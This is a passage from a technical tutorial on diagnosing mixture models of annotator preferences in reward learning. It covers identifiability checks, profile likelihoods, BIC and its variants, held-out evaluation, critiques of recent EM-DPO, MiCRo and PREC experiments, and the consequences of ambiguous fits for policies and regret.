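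In practice, very small singular values matter as much as exact zeros. For anonymous votes, if each row is multiplied by $\sqrt{n_j/[P_j(1-P_j)]}$, where $n_j$ is the number of votes behind probability $P_j$, the reciprocal of a singular value is the approximate standard error of the corresponding combination of parameters. In the earlier example of nearly opposite types, 70 per cent of people have weight 1 and 30 per cent have weight −1.2. With 10,000 single votes spread evenly over feature differences of 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the singular values are about 159, 13 and 0.66. The rank is full, but the weight of −1.2 has a standard error of 1.4. If 5,000 people instead vote twice each on the same pair, the smallest singular value rises to about 7 and the standard error falls to 0.14.

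**This test is local**, so it can miss a distant setting that fits equally well. The two populations that single votes cannot distinguish are an example. With one feature and varied pairs, the matrix has full rank when 40 per cent have weight $b$ and 60 per cent are indifferent. Its rank drops from three to two when 70 per cent have $b$ and 30 per cent have $-b$, because the columns for the two weights are then proportional. The test therefore gives a warning only if the search found the second solution, so an analyst should run it on every leading solution.

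A whole neural network nearly always fails the test because many of its weights are redundant. Testing linear reward functions on frozen features is more informative. With many different prompts, each row can be the gradient of one annotator's log-likelihood, or of one vote's log-likelihood if the model ignores who voted. Shen and colleagues fitted ten linear heads to about 5,800 comparisons from RPR, a dataset of answers rated on nine criteria. Their frozen Llama 3.2 model has 3,072 features, so the heads have about 30,700 weights in total. The votes alone cannot determine that many weights. The heads may still predict well, but their weights must depend partly on how training started and when it stopped.

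### Hold a share fixed

**The fourth step is to trace the likelihood as one type's share varies.** The analyst fixes that share at, say, 5 per cent, maximises the likelihood over all the other parameters, and repeats this at 10, 15 and so on up to 95 per cent. The resulting curve is called a profile likelihood. In EM, this only means skipping the update of the fixed share and rescaling the other shares. Each point needs several starts, including the solutions at neighbouring points, because a failed search looks like a dip in the curve.

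Suppose 200 annotators judge one pair, and half choose A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. If the votes exactly match their expected frequencies, the log-likelihood changes as follows.

| Share of the first type held at | One vote each | Two votes each | Three votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | −3.1 |
| 30% | 0 | −3.2 | −12.1 |

With one vote per person, the log-likelihood curve is flat, so the data provide no information about the share. With two votes, the curve is flat over the range found earlier, 39 to 61 per cent. With three, it has a clear peak. The usual 95 per cent interval contains the shares whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, here about 42 to 58 per cent. This rule is unreliable near a share of zero.

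If the true shares are 70 and 30 per cent, the curve has two equal peaks, because the share the analyst fixes can belong to either type. The two peaks are another case of label switching and do not indicate a problem.

### Simulate and refit

**Step 5: refitting the model to artificial votes generated from the fit.** Each repetition draws a type for each real annotator according to the fitted shares, then simulates that person's votes on exactly the pairs they saw. It then refits the model with the full multi-start procedure and matches the resulting types to those that produced the data. The check needs at least 20 repetitions. If the refits don't recover the types even though the model is true by construction, there is little reason to trust the real fit either.

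The refits must not all start from the true parameters. With one vote per person, EM can stay wherever it starts, so the refits would seem to recover the types perfectly. One extra run from the true parameters is still useful to compare with the ordinary starts. If that run reaches a higher likelihood than the ordinary starts, the search is failing. If the likelihoods are equal but the types differ, the design does not identify the types. If the ordinary starts reach a higher likelihood with different types, there are too few votes.

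A fit can recover each type's rewards without reliably identifying which type each person belongs to. Zhu and colleagues simulated trajectories from groups with known rewards and refitted the correct model 50 times for each setting. When each trajectory had only ten actions, adding trajectories improved the estimated rewards but hardly improved the classification. Longer trajectories improved both. Having few votes per person limits classification in the same way. If two equally common types choose A with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, classifying annotators from three votes each puts 22 per cent of them in the wrong type, even when the analyst knows all the parameters.

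Successful refits show that the design and the search would work if the model were right, but they do not test whether the model is right. To test that, the analyst can compare the simulated votes with the real ones on features that the fit did not target directly, such as how often one person contradicts an earlier answer.

### Why the usual test fails for an extra type

Adding a type never lowers the log-likelihood of the fit, so a comparison must allow for improvement by chance. The standard likelihood-ratio test doubles the increase and compares it with a chi-square distribution that has one degree of freedom per additional parameter. Its theory requires the simpler model to be an ordinary interior point of the larger one. An unneeded type violates this requirement because either its share is zero or its rewards duplicate another type's, and the derivative matrix is rank-deficient in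 both cases.

In the smallest case, everyone votes twice on one pair and has the same probability of choosing A. A second type adds two parameters, so the standard 5 per cent threshold for twice the rise in log-likelihood is 5.99. But the second type improves the fit only when people's two votes match more often than chance predicts, which happens in about half of all samples. In the other half, the rise is exactly zero. The correct threshold is therefore 2.71, and a test at 5.99 gives a false alarm in only 0.7 per cent of samples instead of 5. In richer models, the standard threshold can instead give too many false alarms, because an extra type can be fitted along whichever of many reward directions best matches the noise.

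Simulation gives a better threshold for deciding whether a third type is necessary. An analyst can generate datasets from the two-type fit, fit both two and three types to each, and count how often the log-likelihood rises by at least as much as it did in the real data. Both searches need enough starting points, because a poor search for three types understates the rise.

### BIC and its alternatives

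The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) avoids the test by putting a price on each parameter:

$$\text{BIC} = -2\ell + d \log n,$$

where $\ell$ is the maximised log-likelihood, $d$ the number of free parameters and $n$ the number of independent observations. The model with the lowest value wins. In the three-group example, each type has three choice probabilities, so $d = 4K-1$, and $n$ is the 100 annotators.

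| Types | Log-likelihood | Free parameters | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1,955.2 | 3 | 3,924 |
| 2 | −1,473.5 | 7 | 2,979 |
| 3 | −1,083.3 | 11 | 2,217 |
| 4 | −1,083.3 | 15 | 2,236 |

BIC correctly selects three types, but only if the search finds the global optimum. If the search stops at the local optimum that fits two types to the group of 40, the three-type BIC would be 2,998, and the analyst would choose two types, mistaking a failed search for evidence for a smaller model.

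Because votes from one person are not independent, $n$ should count annotators. Each further type in the example then has to raise the log-likelihood by 9.2 points. Counting all 3,000 votes would raise that threshold to 16.0 and make a small group harder to find. Zhu and colleagues likewise count trajectories, not actions. In their simulations, BIC selected the correct numbers of reward and randomness groups in 90 to 100 per cent of samples, but each sample contained 300 trajectories of 1,000 actions each, which is far more evidence per individual than most annotators provide.

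BIC approximates a Bayesian calculation by assuming that the likelihood has a single rounded peak, apart from the copies created by renumbering the types. A superfluous type produces a ridge instead, which makes BIC's penalty too large. With one pair, at least two votes per annotator and one real type, the Bayesian penalty for a second type is about a quarter of $\log n$ in log-likelihood, where $n$ is the number of annotators. This holds if the prior spreads over all shares and choice probabilities. BIC's penalty is the full $\log n$, which for 100 annotators is 4.6 points instead of 1.2. BIC therefore tends to select too few types and may miss a small minority.

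Two variants of BIC allow for ridges in the likelihood. The widely applicable BIC (WBIC) averages the log-likelihood over draws from a flattened posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to the power $1/\log n$. It requires a prior and a sampler that can move between solutions. The singular BIC replaces the $d/2$ in BIC's penalty with a smaller number that depends on how many types are unnecessary, and someone has to derive or bound that number for the model in use. Like BIC, both variants assume independent annotators, and neither can correct a wrong choice curve.

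### Held-out annotators

Cross-validation makes fewer assumptions, but what it tests depends on how the analyst splits the data. When half the population chooses A with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, one held-out vote from each new annotator cannot distinguish the true mixture from a one-type model, because both give A a probability of 0.5. With two votes from each new annotator, the mixture's average joint log-likelihood is −1.16 and the one-type model's is −1.39. Scoring all of a new annotator's votes jointly tests which opinions occur together and how common each type is.

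Another common split hides some of each annotator's votes and predicts them from that person's remaining votes. This tests whether types help to personalise predictions, but it can also give a high score to a type that fits only one prolific annotator, whose hidden votes resemble the visible ones. Holding out whole annotators reveals that such a type is useless for new people. When the purpose is personalisation, the analyst can hold out whole annotators, use some of each one's votes to estimate their type, and score predictions on the rest. Prompts that appear in both parts of the split can inflate the score of a large network, so some prompts should be new as well.

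### Empty, duplicate and very small types

A type with a share near zero is *empty*, and two types that make the same predictions are *duplicates*. One can test a suspected duplicate by merging the two types, adding their shares, refitting and checking whether the held-out likelihood falls.

In the ten-head RPR fit of Shen and colleagues, the accuracies of heads 4 and 10 differ by less than eight percentage points on each of the nine criteria and are identical on three. These similar scores suggest duplication but don't establish it, because two heads can be equally accurate while making mistakes on different pairs. Shen and colleagues rightly suggest merging heads whose *predictions* correlate strongly on held-out data.

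They also report that too many types do little harm, since accuracy stays stable as $K$ grows. But they measure the accuracy of the best head on each criterion, which favours large $K$. One RPR criterion has 53 test pairs, and the best of ten heads guessing independently at random would get about 61 per cent of them right on average. Best-of-$K$ scores can therefore show that a useful head exists, but they don't show whether the mixture has the right number of types.

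A very small type may be a few careless people, a few people whose votes happened to agree, or a real minority. A bootstrap over annotators shows whether the type keeps reappearing, though a type with three members out of 200 will have no members in about 5 per cent of resamples. Asking the type's members for more votes is worthwhile before deleting it. If the type's rewards predict the new votes well, the type is real.

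### When no number of types is right

Chidambaram and colleagues concede that preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum, but defend discrete types as a standard approximation that is easier to interpret. When people vote only a few times, a good fit cannot show whether their preferences are discrete or continuous. Suppose annotators' probabilities of choosing A in some pair are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so there are no groups. If each annotator votes three times on that pair, a quarter of them choose A three times, a quarter twice, a quarter once and a quarter never. Two equally large types, with probabilities of 0.79 and 0.21 of choosing A, produce exactly these frequencies.

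In any population, $K$ suitable types can match the averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^{2K-1}$, which are the only information that $2K-1$ votes per person on one pair provide. A perfect fit of two types to three such votes is therefore no evidence that two types exist. A fourth vote begins to show the difference. In the even spread, 20 per cent of people split their four votes two and two, while the two types predict 16.7 per cent.

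If preferences vary continuously, the best number of types keeps rising as data accumulate, because a larger sample can support a finer approximation. Fitting the model to random subsets of 25, 50 and 100 per cent of the annotators reveals this pattern, although a wrong choice curve can cause it too. The analyst should also fit a continuous alternative, such as a normal distribution of weights, and compare it with the mixture on held-out annotators. If the continuous model does as well, the types may still be a convenient summary, but their number and boundaries are the analyst's choices.

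### What recent papers report

Few recent papers on preference mixtures report enough for a reader to carry out even the first two checks.

| Work | Choice of $K$ | Starts of the mixture fit | Variation reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chidambaram and colleagues | 4, from validation reward margins | One k-means method; no restarts reported | None |
| Shen and colleagues | Set by hand, with a comparison of several values | None reported | Five runs of the second stage; none for the mixture fit |
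| Kim and colleagues | 2, 3 and 5, fixed in advance | None reported in the main text | Three random populations of simulated users |
| Zhu and colleagues (trajectories) | BIC | Many; the highest likelihood wins | 50 simulated samples per setting |

Chidambaram and colleagues report no random seeds or error bars. They chose four types for both datasets, although they had simulated the personality data from three. The validation accuracies showed no trend, and the reward margins either peaked at four types or rose only slightly beyond it. Each margin came from the best model in the ensemble, so it has the same bias towards large $K$ as the best-head score. The comparison with their clustering baseline has a related problem, because the appendix describes that baseline as having two clusters, which gave it two chances to match each group while EM-DPO had four.

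Shen and colleagues draw different labelled examples to adjust the shares in each of their five runs but keep the reward heads the same. Their error bars therefore do not show whether a second mixture fit would find the same heads. Kim and colleagues vary the simulated users' tastes, so the spread in their results combines differences between populations with any differences between fits. They fix $K$ because a company may have to validate every robot policy it deploys, so their $K$ limits the number of policies rather than estimating how many kinds of user exist.

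Without the likelihoods of several starts, nobody outside the project can tell whether the types are stable or the result of one lucky or unlucky run. A disclosure standard could require these likelihoods. None of these omissions shows that the fits are wrong.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts end at different likelihoods | Local optima or unfinished runs | Run all of them to convergence | More, and more varied, starts |
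| Equal likelihoods, but types predict different choices | Non-identifiability | Rank of the derivative matrix; profile of a share | Another kind of feedback, such as several votes per person |
| Fits stay close to their starting values | Single-vote data, or slow convergence | Start from very different values | Link votes by annotator; run longer |
| All runs end at the one-type likelihood | Starts too similar, or no lasting disagreement | Wider starts; repeated questions | Better starts, or a single reward function |
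| Full rank but a tiny singular value | Types nearly opposite or nearly identical | Standard errors; simulated refits | More informative questions, then more annotators |
| Types do not return in simulated refits | Poor search, weak design or too few votes | Add one start from the true values | More starts, or more votes per person |
| Two types make the same predictions | Superfluous type | Merge them and refit | Fewer types |
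| A type has only a handful of members | Overfitting or a real minority | Bootstrap over annotators; new votes from its members | Stronger penalty, or more data from that group |
| Good on held-out votes, poor on held-out annotators | A type has memorised individuals | Remove prolific annotators and refit | Fewer types or a stronger penalty |
| The best $K$ rises with the sample | Continuous preferences or a wrong choice curve | Refit on subsets; fit a continuous model | Continuous model, or types as a summary only |

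## What an ambiguous fit does to reward models and policies

Two fits with equal likelihood and different types can still lead to the same policy, depending on what the policy is for. The two populations from earlier, which cannot be distinguished using single votes, illustrate this. In the *opposed* population, 70 per cent of annotators have weights $b$ and 30 per cent have $-b$. In the *mostly indifferent* population, 40 per cent have weights $b$ and 60 per cent have no preference. Suppose a system can give one of three answers, X, Y or Z, whose rewards are 1, 0 and −1 for people with weights $b$, −1, 0 and 1 for people with $-b$, and all 0 for indifferent people. A type's *regret* is the reward it loses by not getting its favourite answer.

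| Use of the fit | Opposed population | Mostly indifferent population |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of X, Y and Z | 0.4, 0, −0.4 | 0.4, 0, −0.4 |
| Answer with the highest average reward | X | X |
| Answer with the smallest worst regret | Y | X |
| Best answer for each type | X for 70%, Z for 30% | X for 40%, any answer for 60% |

A developer who wants the highest average reward can ignore the ambiguity, since both populations have the same average weights, $0.4b$. But if everybody is given X, 30 per cent of the opposed population get the answer they like least, while nobody in the mostly indifferent population does.

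A developer who wants to protect the worst-off type needs to know which population is real. Serving X to the opposed population leaves the minority with a regret of 2, whereas the compromise Y would limit everyone's regret to 1. Serving Y to the mostly indifferent population leaves 40 per cent of people one point worse off and benefits nobody. Without further data, Y is the cautious choice, because its worst regret is 1 in either population. But no policy can guard against every disagreement that the votes fail to rule out. As an earlier example showed, 60 per cent of the annotators could also be two equal groups with weights $c$ and $-c$ for any $c$.

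The outcome also depends on how harm is measured. MaxMin-RLHF maximises the lowest reward of any type, but votes do not determine the level of a type's rewards. Adding 5 to all the rewards of people with weights $-b$ would change none of their votes, yet people with weights $b$ would then always have the lowest reward, and the rule would choose X instead of Y. Regret avoids this problem because the added constant cancels. It still depends on the scale of the rewards, so a type whose members vote carelessly will get little protection because its fitted rewards and regrets will be small.

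### When votes determine the average reward

With linear rewards, the average weights can be determined from votes between answers with nearly equal features. In the series given earlier, the slope of the vote share at a feature difference of zero is a quarter of the average weights, whether the types are opposite, indifferent or infinitely many. This requires feature differences that vary continuously around zero in every direction. Aouad and colleagues call this the weakest known sufficient condition for determining the average.

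Near-ties carry little information per vote. Suppose 70 per cent of people give one feature a weight of 3 and 30 per cent give it −3, for an average of 1.2. Estimating the slope from votes at a feature difference of 1 gives 0.72, which is far too low. A difference of 0.2 gives 1.17, but reaching a standard error of 0.1 then takes about 10,000 votes, compared with about 350 at a difference of 1.

Without features that connect many pairs, the votes may carry almost no information about the average reward, because a person's reward can be arbitrarily large but their effect on the vote share is limited. Aouad and colleagues describe a population in which most people slightly prefer one option and a minority strongly prefers the other. If 70 per cent give the first option a reward advantage of 1 and 30 per cent give it −3, it wins 52.6 per cent of the votes, although its average advantage is −0.2.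 If the minority gives it −100 instead, it still wins 51.2 per cent, but its average advantage falls to −29.3.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved that no algorithm that learns rewards from anonymous comparisons can guarantee an output within any fixed distance, however large, of a population's average rewards. This holds even with two annotators, two options and unlimited data, and after correcting for the arbitrary constant in the rewards.

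For example, suppose two annotators' votes favour option A 40 per cent of the time. If both choose it with probability 0.4, their average reward difference is −0.41. If one chooses it with probability 0.799999 and the other with probability 0.000001, the average is −6.2. Moving the second probability still closer to zero, while keeping the vote share at 40 per cent, can make the average as low as we like. Since the algorithm receives the same 40 per cent in every case, it must return the same answer for all these populations.

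The theorem is less damaging in the two-annotator case, because the votes determine which answer has the higher average reward. If the reward differences are $u$ and $v$ and A wins less than half the votes, then $\sigma(u) + \sigma(v) < 1$, so $\sigma(u) < \sigma(-v)$ and $u + v < 0$. A policy that picks the answer with the highest average reward would therefore be right. The size of the difference matters when training weighs the reward against something else, such as the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model. With unequal groups, as in the 70/30 example, even the order of the average rewards can be wrong.

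Procaccia and colleagues point out that their result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' theorem on mixtures of two types, which requires at least five options. So a mixture fit could in principle recover an average that no method can recover from two options, but only by assuming that the Bradley–Terry formula and the number of types are correct.

### Estimating the average without the types

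Two equally common annotators cause no trouble for the order because their rewards are always symmetric around the average. Aouad and colleagues build their method, the *sign estimator*, on this property. If tastes in the whole population are symmetric around the average, the option with the higher average reward wins more than half the votes on every pair. The sign estimator therefore looks for the reward function whose higher-scored answers match as many votes as possible, ignoring the size of the score differences. Ordinary reward learning instead fits the vote shares, which can give a wrong direction even when tastes are symmetric.

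Suppose half the population has weights (2, −1) on two features and half has (0, 1), so the average is (1, 0). If the feature differences are independent and normally distributed, the single Bradley–Terry model that best fits the votes has a weight vector about 13 degrees away from the average, however much data there is. Yet on every pair, the majority prefers the answer with more of the first feature, which is the same answer that the average weights favour.

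The change to the code is small. It replaces the usual loss with a smooth curve that becomes steeper during training, because counting agreements exactly gives no gradient. However, convergence is slower. The proven error shrinks with the cube root of the number of votes, so halving it takes eight times as many votes, compared with four times for an ordinary regression.

The sign estimator's symmetry assumption limits where it works. In the example with a 30 per cent minority that cares intensely, the estimator would follow the 52.6 per cent majority and make the same mistake as ordinary reward learning. Aouad and colleagues use a population of this kind to criticise the standard method, but their own estimator cannot correct the mistake.

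Their experiment used 200 simulated people, or "digital twins", built from real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin would be to prefer one answer over the other for 43,834 pairs of answers from a dataset of helpful dialogues. The researchers then fitted a linear reward function with 2,880 features to each twin's probabilities and treated those 200 functions as the truth. The paper describes a sample of 4,000 users with five votes each, or 20,000 votes, but gives its main results for 200,000 votes.

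| | Ordinary reward learning | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between estimated and true average weights | 63° | 42° |
| Pairs ranked differently from the true average | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| The same, with the variance of tastes 12 times larger | 18.2% | 11.2% |

An error of 42 degrees is still large. It would cause disagreement on 23 per cent of pairs if feature differences were equally likely to point in any direction. The reported disagreement is only 8.2 per cent, which suggests that most of the error lies in directions in which these answers hardly differ. A policy trained on the estimate could produce answers that do differ in those directions, and the reported disagreement would then understate the error.

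Aouad and colleagues also compared their method, the sign estimator, with mixtures fitted by a version of EM. For each mixture, they averaged the fitted types' weights in proportion to the number of users in each type. With two types, this average did better than ordinary reward learning, but results got worse with three and five. The sign estimator beat all of them without using anyone's identity. They suggest that the larger mixtures either split the data too finely or stopped at poor solutions.

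Both explanations are plausible, because the design put the mixtures at a disadvantage. It assigned each user entirely to one type from a handful of votes, and the paper describes random starting values near the pooled estimate, with no search for the best of several starts. The comparison therefore favours the sign estimator over a common way of fitting mixtures, but it is weak evidence about a carefully fitted one. The two-type mixture improved the estimate of the average even though the simulated population had 200 different reward functions, so a mixture can help with the average when its types are not real.

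### Small errors overall, large errors within groups

A reward model can match a population's average preferences without matching those of any group within it. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, demonstrates this with simulated votes from two groups with opposing preferences over five attributes. A single reward model fitted to all the votes had weights close to zero. Its mean squared error was 0.008 for the whole population but 0.06 to 0.07 within the groups, roughly eight times as much. A typical prediction was therefore about 25 percentage points (the square root of 0.065) away from what a group's members would choose.

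A second simulation varied how far the groups' preferences differed. The ratio of the error within groups to the overall error, which the paper calls the masking ratio, rose from 1.08 when the groups did not differ to 4.32 at the largest difference. However, this ratio can rise even when the groups are no worse off. When two equal groups are exactly opposed, a single model can match the overall vote shares perfectly, so with more data the overall error approaches zero and the ratio grows without limit. Reporting the two errors separately would avoid this problem.

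Both results come from simulations with the Bradley–Terry model, so they illustrate the algebra but do not measure how often real groups conflict in this way. The paper's general claim is that aggregate comparisons cannot identify the groups at any sample size. This holds for exactly opposed groups but is too broad for finite mixtures. The similar claim by Raheja and Pochhi is too broad in the same way.

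The paper proposes that work on serving diverse preferences should disclose four things:

- which subgroups make up the data
- the estimated preferences within each subgroup, with their uncertainty
- how much the data leave unidentified
- how the results change with the assumptions about the mixture

The last two items are the most valuable for a fitted mixture. For the votes in the opening example, an accurate statement under the third item would be that anywhere from 0 to 30 per cent of annotators may hold weights $-b$. A paper that reported only the best-fitting types would leave out this range. The list does not mention the search, so a paper could satisfy all four items and still present a local optimum. Adding the likelihoods reached from several starting points would correct that omission.

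### Four countries

Chidambaram and colleagues tested a complete pipeline, from votes to a single fair policy, on opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. They simulated 1,500 training users with 32 questions each, for a total of 48,000 comparisons. They drew each user's preferred answer from the distribution of answers in that user's country and chose the rejected answer at random from the other options. They then used EM-DPO to fit four language models without data on users' countries.

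| Country (share of users) | Ordinary DPO | EM-DPO | Models trained with the true countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (15%) | 68.1 | 71.0 | 70.3 |
| Indonesia (20%) | 73.2 | 71.5 | 74.0 |
| Mexico (30%) | 75.4 | 74.7 | 73.8 |
| Pakistan (35%) | 75.4 | 76.7 | 77.9 |

EM-DPO correctly predicted an average of 73.5 per cent of choices across the four countries, against 73.0 per cent for ordinary DPO, even though the evaluation picked the best of its four models for each country on that country's own test data. It did better than ordinary DPO for Britain and Pakistan and worse for Indonesia and Mexico, which together have half the users. Models trained with the users' true countries averaged only 74.0 per cent. Knowing a user's country could add little, so the experiment could hardly show whether EM-DPO had found the right types.

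EM-DPO looks better on reward margins, the average difference in implied reward between chosen and rejected answers. Its margins were higher than those of ordinary DPO in every country, and even exceeded those of the models trained with the true labels. Chidambaram and colleagues take this as a sign that the method found structure within the countries. But a margin also grows when a model becomes more confident without becoming more accurate, and judging by the accuracies, this probably explains much of the difference.

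The second stage of the pipeline combines the four models into one policy. It trains a single model on everyone's choices, measures each type's regret, gives more weight to the types with the most regret, and repeats. The worst-off type had a regret of 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for picking one of the four models at random. The other three types had no regret.

This is a clear improvement on the paper's own measure, but it assumes that the fitted types are correct, because both a type's reward and its best attainable policy come from that type's fitted model. Chidambaram and colleagues openly state their assumption that EM-DPO has correctly identified each group. If it had misclassified a dissenting minority as indifferent, the dissenters' losses would not appear in any regret.

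In the personality experiment, the combined policy had a worst regret of 3.44, against 4.14 for ordinary DPO. These regrets were computed for four fitted types, although the data contained three personalities. Even the fit to three-way choices predicted the choices of the two opposite personalities only 58 per cent of the time, so low regret for the fitted types is weak evidence that the policy served those two personalities well. The personalities were simulated, so their true rewards were available, and regrets computed from those rewards would have shown whether it did.

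### Whether better results show that the types are real

Shen and colleagues compared MiCRo, which lets the shares of its types vary with the prompt, with a single reward model trained on the same comparisons. MiCRo's average accuracy on the RPR dataset was 82.2 per cent, against 65.9 for the single model. On HelpSteer2 the averages were 78.3 and 76.3. But MiCRo did worse than the single model on three of RPR's nine criteria, including storytelling (75.3 against 83.8), and on two of the five in HelpSteer2.

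The size of the RPR gain depends heavily on the training data. Shen and colleagues built the comparisons from ratings on separate criteria, mixed them without labels and left out every pair on which all the criteria agreed. A single reward function does badly on such data because the criteria conflict. When they instead trained both methods on a large general dataset and tested them on RPR, the single model reached 80.0 per cent and MiCRo 81.1.

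Some of the fitted heads match the criteria well, so the types are real in one sense, but they are not evidence for groups of people. The accuracy also does not show that the division into heads is unique, since a different set of heads covering the same range of preferences might have worked just as well once the second stage had adjusted the shares.

The robot experiments of Kim and colleagues test the policies better because they score each policy by the simulated users' true preferences rather than the fitted rewards. The thirty users gave different weights to three qualities of movement, such as stability and energy efficiency, and each labelled 50 or 100 short trajectories as good or bad. Kim and colleagues' method, PREC, grouped the users into two, three or five types and trained one policy per type.

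PREC generally gave higher average satisfaction than one policy for everybody or a separate policy for each user, with or without errors in the labels. It also did better for the worst-off 30 per cent of users. The small weight it gives to users outside a type especially helped the worst-off in one of the four simulated environments, where their average satisfaction rose from 0.364 to 0.481 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another environment, their average reached only 0.165. Small differences in these results deserve some caution because one variant has a higher geometric mean than ordinary mean, which is impossible for the same set of satisfactions.

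Fits with two, three and five types all did well, though at most one of these can be the true number. This is probably because, with 50 noisy labels per person, pooling labels from similar people reduces error more than ignoring their remaining differences increases it. Dividing a continuous range of tastes into a few groups can bring this benefit even if the boundaries are arbitrary. Kim and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they leave tests with real people to future work.

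### Placing a new user

A policy for each type is useful only if the system can identify a new user's type. The natural rule is to run the E-step with the fitted parameters held fixed and choose the type with the highest responsibility.

This rule often misclassifies members of small types when each user has cast few votes. Suppose 90 per cent of users choose A with probability 0.3 on each of several questions, and 10 per cent choose it with probability 0.7. After three votes, the rule places a user in the minority only if all three were for A. That happens for 34 per cent of minority members, so about two thirds of them would get the majority's policy. The overall error rate is 9 per cent, only slightly below the 10 per cent that would result from assigning everybody to the majority. With nine votes, the rule places 73 per cent of the minority correctly.

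If the system ignored the shares, it would place 78 per cent of the minority correctly after three votes but misplace 22 per cent of the majority. Questions on which the types disagree more help both groups. If the types choose A with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, two votes would place 81 per cent of the minority correctly. The system should begin with the pairs on which the fitted types disagree most. It can also use an average policy until one type is clearly more probable. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, 16 labelled comparisons per criterion were enough to choose weights for MiCRo's heads that raised the RPR accuracy to 89.7 per cent.

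An ambiguous fit makes some users impossible to classify correctly. If a user has weights $-b$ but the fit contains only people with weights $b$ and people who are indifferent, the system will classify that user as indifferent, however often they vote against $b$. It will then treat all answers as equally good for them.

But the new votes can reveal the mistake, because they all come from the same person. An indifferent user has a probability of only 1 in 1,024 of voting against $b$ ten times in a row. Among 10,000 users, 60 per cent of whom were truly indifferent, about six would do so by chance. If instead 30 per cent of the 10,000 had weights $-b$ and voted accordingly 80 per cent of the time, about 320 would do so. A developer can therefore distinguish the two cases, which the training data did not allow, by tracking users whose votes no type predicts well.

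### Naming the types

It is easy to name fitted types after social groups. The country experiment does not justify doing so, even though its types were countries, because the simulation drew each answer separately from a national poll. A simulated Mexican who supported one policy was therefore no more likely than any other simulated Mexican to support a related one. Lasting disagreement within a country became noise, so the only groups left to find were the countries.

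Real data would be less tidy. Suppose a fitted type contains 60 per cent of the Mexican users and 20 per cent of everyone else. With the country shares above, 56 per cent of its members would be Mexican. The name "the Mexican type" would be wrong for 44 per cent of its members and would overlook the 40 per cent of Mexican users who belong to other types. If the fit is ambiguous, another solution with the same likelihood may divide the users differently, and a different name may then seem to fit.

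A type's name can also change how people use it. A developer might start assigning new users to types by nationality instead of by their votes, which would give many of them the wrong policy. Shen and colleagues warn that a reward head may encode harmful preferences, and they suggest switching off heads that give high scores to answers marked as rejected in safety datasets. Switching off a head named after a group of people would look like a judgement on that group, even though the head may reflect a criterion, a misreading of the question or a chance result of the search.

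It is safer to describe a type by what it predicts, for example "prefers short answers to factual questions". To claim that a type is linked to a social group, researchers should record group membership independently, report the overlap in both directions and check that it appears in all the leading solutions.

### When sound prediction is enough

People usually defend an ambiguous mixture by saying that users experience its predictions and never its parameters. This is true of anything that depends only on the distribution of the data. In the opening example, both fits predict the next anonymous vote equally well and give the same average. PREC also succeeded with several different numbers of types, which shows that good policies can come from types that are only a modelling convenience.

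An ambiguous fit fails when its intended use requires information the data doesn't contain. Fits that agree on single votes can disagree about the same person's second vote, about choices among three answers, or about a new market with a different mix of types. Protecting the worst-off type and giving each type its own policy also require information missing from the data.

Training a policy can also require the reward model to score answers unlike those it was fitted to. If the number of citations in the data is always proportional to length, as in an earlier example, one fit may reward length and another citations. A policy trained on the first fit could learn to write long answers without citations, while a policy trained on the second could learn to add citations to short ones. If one of these policies disappointed its users, held-out votes on the old answers would not show it.

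A developer can test the defence for a particular use before training anything. This takes a few hundred prompts, each with several candidate answers that vary more widely than those in the training data. For every leading solution, the developer computes which answer the intended rule would choose, such as the one with the highest average, the one with the smallest worst regret or the favourite of each type. If the solutions lead to the same choices on nearly all prompts, the ambiguity hardly matters for that use. Where the choices differ, the regret that each solution assigns to the other's choice shows how much the difference matters, and those are the prompts on which to collect repeated votes or rankings. The test covers only the solutions that the search found. In the opening example, a search that always stopped at indifferent types would pass the test and still miss the 30 per cent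 who want the opposite.
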